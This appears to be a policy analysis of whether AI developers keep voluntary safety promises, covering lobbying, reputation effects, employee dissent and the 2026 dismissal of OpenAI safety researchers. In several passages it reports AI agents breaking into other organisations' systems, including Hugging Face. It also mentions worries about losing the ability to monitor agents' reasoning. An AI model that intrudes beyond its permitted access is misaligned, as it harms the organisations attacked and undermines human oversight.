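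Sacks was harsher in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "regulatory capture", meaning that the company stoked fear to obtain rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said, but a sincere company can still benefit from the rules it proposes. However, Anthropic would not have proposed exempting small developers if it were trying to crush start-ups with paperwork. OpenAI also wanted duties to fall on a few of the best-funded laboratories.

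The charge of self-interest is more plausible when the rivals are Chinese. Many open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from China. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, found the timing of the calls for slower progress "very suspicious", though she also thought the companies had real safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

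Amodei's November proposals would affect those rivals in opposite ways. The 60-to-90-day wait would bind American developers and might use up as much as half to three-quarters of a four-month lead, while the three chip-export bills he supported would slow Chinese developers. A company that wanted only to hurt its rivals would have asked for the export controls without the wait, but the controls make the wait much easier for Anthropic to accept. Anthropic had also called for export controls before the current debate about pacing, so Loke's point about timing applies less to that request.

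Changed circumstances explain OpenAI's record best. Its Seoul promise did not change between 2024, when the company opposed SB 1047, and 2026, when it asked for mandatory rules. In that time, AI became much more capable, and OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. Democrats also won sweeping victories in the November midterms, which made safety legislation more likely. The elections came too late to explain the September announcement, although OpenAI could have anticipated the results from polls. A company that expects a law has good reason to help write it, so its public support is weak evidence that it wanted one.

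### Laws that require what developers already do

Karnofsky has observed that rules are easier to pass when they require what developers already do. On a favorable reading, a voluntary practice shows legislators that a requirement is feasible, and companies that already follow it have less reason to oppose the bill. The law then extends the practice to competitors that never adopted it. California's SB 53 fits this account well, since most large developers already had safety frameworks when the state began requiring them.

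If legislators start from existing practice, developers can also limit a law by deciding in advance which rules seem feasible, and a practice that companies abandon becomes harder to require. For example, SB 53 left out Anthropic's commitment to pause, and the company dropped that commitment within two months of the law taking effect.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider, and 13 described direct advocacy. The interviews record the experts' concerns but do not measure how often either practice occurred. They also predate the larger sums that developers have since spent. But a safety framework would influence a law through agenda-setting, which would hardly appear in lobbying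 disclosures.

Most of the bills that developers supported fit both readings, because a statute can look the same whether the practice it requires is good or merely convenient for developers. Provisions that go beyond current practice are more informative. Anthropic has asked for one that would burden it, the long wait between models, and drafted another that would protect it, the requirement for a judge's order. In negotiations over a federal bill, it would probably have to give up something to get either. If its lobbyists gave up the wait to keep the judge's order requirement, the self-serving reading would become much more convincing.

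## How reputation and company culture change the effect

The same safety promise can restrain one developer much more than another. Much depends on how each company's reputation affects the response to a breach, and on whether anyone inside the company objects when keeping the promise would delay a launch.

### Reputation as protection and as a liability

Research on other industries suggests that a good reputation can soften or worsen the reaction to bad news. *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2008) examined 178 legal and regulatory actions against firms between 1993 and 2003, using an event study, which compares a firm's share price around the day of the news with the price expected from the wider market's movements. Social responsibility activities that benefited society at large gave firms some protection from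 bad news, but activities aimed at trading partners gave none, perhaps because they look like ordinary business. The proposed explanation is that people who already think well of a firm judge its violations less harshly.

Similarly, Flammer (2013) found that share prices fell less after reports of environmental harm if the company had a strong environmental record. However, the average fall grew larger over time as outside pressure on companies increased.

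Car buyers seem to have been less forgiving of reputable companies. In *The liability of good reputation* (2006), Rhee and Haunschild studied American car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that makers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty. A recall is more surprising to someone who bought a car for its quality than to someone whose car was already known to be unreliable.

The type of failure may explain part of the difference. A firm can earn goodwill through charity and then get into trouble over something unrelated, whereas a recall directly contradicts a reputation for quality. If so, a developer's gifts to schools might soften the reaction to a safety failure, but a reputation for safety would make the reaction worse. Flammer's result does not fit this explanation, because the good record and the harm in her study were both environmental. Investors may judge differently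 from customers, since they mostly care about how much an incident will reduce profits.

Reputation can also affect how hard a company tries to improve. Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, found that carmakers with middling reputations did worst at reducing defects. He argues that strong and weak reputations both give a company more reason to learn from its mistakes. By analogy, a safety promise might have the least effect on a developer that people consider neither careful nor reckless. Rhee also points out that most empirical studies examine the benefits of a good reputation, so researchers may have overlooked some drawbacks.

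### The extra penalty for hypocrisy

A developer that breaks its promise may also look hypocritical. In 2017, Jillian Jordan and colleagues published experiments on why people dislike hypocrites. Participants thought better of someone who condemned a wrong, and found the condemnation more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. They judged people more harshly for condemning a wrong they secretly committed than for lying about their own behaviour. But they did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned the wrong and admitted committing it. Admitting an unrelated fault did not protect hypocrites in this way.

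These results concern individuals, but they suggest how a developer could benefit from warning about AI. It may win more trust by condemning a reckless race than by calling itself careful, but it would also lose more if people found it racing in secret. It could avoid much of that loss by openly admitting that it was racing. The State of AI argues that Anthropic's willingness to discuss existential risk has long been part of its brand and has done it unusually little harm.

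Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) found that people saw a company as more hypocritical when it stated its good intentions before behaving badly than when it stated them afterwards. More abstract wording could soften that judgment. This gives a developer reason to keep its promises vague or wait until after an accident to make them.

### Two opposite predictions

In the reputation model, a developer loses R whenever outsiders notice a breach. Goodwill adds a step, because outsiders who notice must also decide whether to blame the company. If they do so with probability q, the expected loss is pqR. Suppose that p is 0.6 and that a developer known for safety has twice as much trust to lose as an ordinary one. Outsiders blame both equally for a clear breach, such as missing a published deadline, but give the trusted developer more benefit of the doubt over an ambiguous one. (The numbers are illustrative.)

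| | Ordinary developer (R = 5) | Developer known for safety (R = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear breach | 0.6 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.7 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 |
| Ambiguous breach | 0.6 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 |

If a developer would lose 1.5 by keeping either promise, the ordinary developer keeps both, while the one known for safety keeps the clear promise and breaks the ambiguous one. The developer known for safety has twice as much to lose from being blamed, so it has less reason than the ordinary developer to keep a promise whenever outsiders would blame it less than half as often. A safety reputation should therefore make a developer more likely to keep clear promises, but it may make it less likely to keep ambiguous ones.

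The reaction to the abandoned pause pledges loosely fits both predictions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic in particular but gave it the highest overall grade. Reputation may not explain either result, though, because Anthropic had also made one of the strongest promises and published more than its rivals.

### Who can impose a cost on a developer

Customers could act fastest. In the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its customers can stop spending at any time. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

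Customers probably would not leave a developer over safety. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. He attributes this mainly to model quality, since customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If customers had been punishing unsafe conduct severely, OpenAI should have lost ground. However, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models in July, so worried customers had no obviously safer leading developer to choose.

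Customers may even punish a developer for keeping a promise. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company's refusal impressed people worried about autonomous weapons but made it look unreliable to some buyers. Keeping a safety commitment can therefore improve a developer's reputation for safety while damaging its reputation as a supplier.

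Public shareholders can't force Anthropic to keep a promise or to break one, because the seven founders jointly control a single share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Shareholders can sell, which would reduce the value of employees' shares and make it harder for the company to raise money later.

Anthropic's signed computing contracts create a stronger financial pressure. The Los Angeles Times estimates them at roughly $500 billion, and thezvi at roughly $800 billion. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes. A long pause that drove customers away would reduce the company's income but not its fixed costs. In the reputation model, these fixed costs raise D, the loss from keeping a promise. But Anthropic held about $131 billion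 in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could easily afford a short delay.

One developer's carelessness can also damage other developers' reputations. Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident involving any leading AI system could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", as quoted in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Chemical companies had the same problem after Bhopal. If the public blames AI companies as a group, a careless developer bears only part of the reputational harm it causes.

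Surveys do not show that the public can tell careful developers from careless ones. Bentley University and Gallup found in 2025 that 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. The question was about businesses in general, most of which use AI without developing it. Researchers could learn more by describing a particular broken promise to customers and asking whether it would change which company they bought from.

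Anthropic's prospectus is also weak evidence of how much breaking a safety commitment would hurt the company. KSAT counts 93 pages of risk factors in the filing, compared with 38 in the filing of its rival SpaceX. Companies list remote dangers partly because investors who have been warned have less reason to sue. The warnings show that Anthropic's management thinks the company could lose its reputation, but not that it expects customers to leave.

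The press can also expose a broken promise, but reporters often depend on people inside a company to tell them what happened. Employees can therefore affect whether a company is penalized, even when someone else imposes the penalty.

### Stated values and perceived values

In 2015, the economists Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found that 85% of S&P 500 companies had a section on corporate culture on their websites, but that the values advertised there had no apparent relationship to the companies' performance.

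The researchers then used surveys in which employees rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words". Companies whose employees considered managers trustworthy and ethical tended to perform better financially, though this may be partly because people think more highly of their managers when business is good. The results are not direct evidence about safety, but they give good reason to trust employees' ratings over a company's website.

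They also found that listed companies were less able than private ones to sustain a culture of integrity. This is a concern for safety promises that a company makes before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and OpenAI had confidentially filed its own paperwork to do so by June, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The founders' control of Anthropic may protect its culture from outside shareholders, but it would not help if their own priorities changed.

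*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, says that OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety-focused teams over roughly two years. The reasoning of Guiso and colleagues suggests that the teams matter more than the mission statement. But closing a team does not prove that its work stopped, because its members may continue it elsewhere in the company.

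Departing employees give some evidence of OpenAI's internal culture. Jan Leike, who co-led its Superalignment team, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety culture had taken second place to attractive products. John Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic a few months later. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* reports that Schulman wanted to concentrate on alignment but said OpenAI's leaders had been keen to invest in that work. Employees who move to a company with a stronger reputation for safety are therefore not always criticizing the one they left.

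### Whether staff enforce promises

Safety-minded employees can hold a company to a promise by threatening to resign, refusing work or telling outsiders about a breach. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Staff pressure produced this promise but did not stop Google from removing it in 2025.

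Employees can use the same power against the people responsible for safety. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and he returned. The board existed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Staff may have thought the directors had acted badly, but a planned sale of employees' shares also depended on the company's survival.

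Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in such a conflict. Some hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain matters. Their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. According to thezvi, employees and founders voting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Employees who give away shares may care more than most about the company's mission. But if the trustees tried to stop a dangerous project, these employees could support the trustees or help the founders overrule them.

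It's hard to tell whether the staff protests of 2026 changed what companies did. The employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July, about two months before Amodei's essay of almost the same name. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and called for a pause, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for slower development. But both companies had already urged a global slowdown in papers published in June (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). The protests may have made the later calls more urgent, but the companies held that position before them.

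A safety reputation can also attract people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere or criticised the company from outside. Some Anthropic recruits relied on the company's promise to pause, which suggests that this happens. Once they join, they have colleagues they respect, shares that may be valuable and a reason to believe that their employer is better than the alternatives. Anyone who has publicly defended the company's promises may also engage in defensive bolstering, which means justifying a position they have already taken instead of reconsidering it.

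Coxon's case supports only half of this account. The State of AI says that he joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its safety reputation. He thought the work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were advancing, and he soon voiced his doubts.

Employees who can discuss danger freely may still be unable to stop it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a colleague of Coxon's put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so an employee who says this is agreeing with the company's chief executive. The number of times someone has delayed a launch by citing a published promise would be more informative. Karnofsky's account of coordination inside Anthropic suggests that promises help in ordinary disputes, before anyone considers resigning.

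Employees also need information to enforce a promise. Anthropic guarantees unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, only about 4% of the roughly 5,300 it had at the end of September. That may be enough if the 200 include people willing to challenge the company's leaders, but most employees have to rely on their colleagues' judgment.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when an organisation declines, the people who care most about quality may leave first, which removes those most likely to complain. If worried researchers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, promises may become harder to enforce at OpenAI and easier at Anthropic. The two companies' conduct could then diverge even if their written promises remained identical.

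### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which published an independent report on the break-in. On 8 October, the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

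Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thought the company really dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

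Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that the researchers also denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

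OpenAI gave a very different account on 9 October. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

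Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to help outside investigators could share something that a confidentiality policy forbids, and managers already annoyed by his criticism could treat the mistake more severely. Outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the policy and what the researchers shared. An independent investigator with access to both could also check how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who had not criticised it.

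The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Wang warned colleagues that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them about awkward results and hurried decisions, but employees who are unsure what they may share are safest saying very little. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a list of what staff may tell evaluators and letting someone outside the employee's management chain decide doubtful cases.

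The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Five weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The letter may have helped by making a retreat more embarrassing, but OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was already finalising contracts with outside assessors.

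### Rules about speaking out

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the terms.

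The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, to provide anonymous ways to report risks, and not to retaliate. Although Anthropic was known for safety, it acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, which could have kept former employees from revealing a broken promise. It told the people who had signed these agreements that they were free to speak.

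California's SB 53 now bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the most serious risks who report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law does not give the same protection for conversations with a private evaluator such as METR or for posts on social media. An employee who notices a broken voluntary promise may therefore have to rely on company policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that several developers' records did not match their policies.

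### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign or speak out are not a random sample of staff. They probably worry more than their colleagues and can better afford to lose their jobs. Satisfied employees rarely make the news, and some unhappy ones stay because they need the salary, expect their shares to rise or think they can do more good from inside. Those who defend the company in public also have money and friendships at stake.

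A company with more public critics among its employees may have the healthier culture. Suppose, using invented figures, that one developer has 200 seriously worried employees, of whom only 1% dare to speak publicly, while another has 20, of whom half do. Outsiders would hear from two people at the first company and ten at the second, although the first has ten times as many worried employees. A lack of public criticism from employees is therefore poor evidence that a developer keeps its promises.

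An anonymous survey would avoid some of this bias. Embedded evaluators could ask employees at several developers whether management's actions match its words, whether they know of a broken safety promise, and whether they would feel safe reporting one. If the evaluators repeated the survey after each change to a safety framework and published the response rates, outsiders could see whether a weaker promise changed how staff judged the company. Some employees would still answer cautiously or not at all, so the evaluators would have to keep individual answers from the company.
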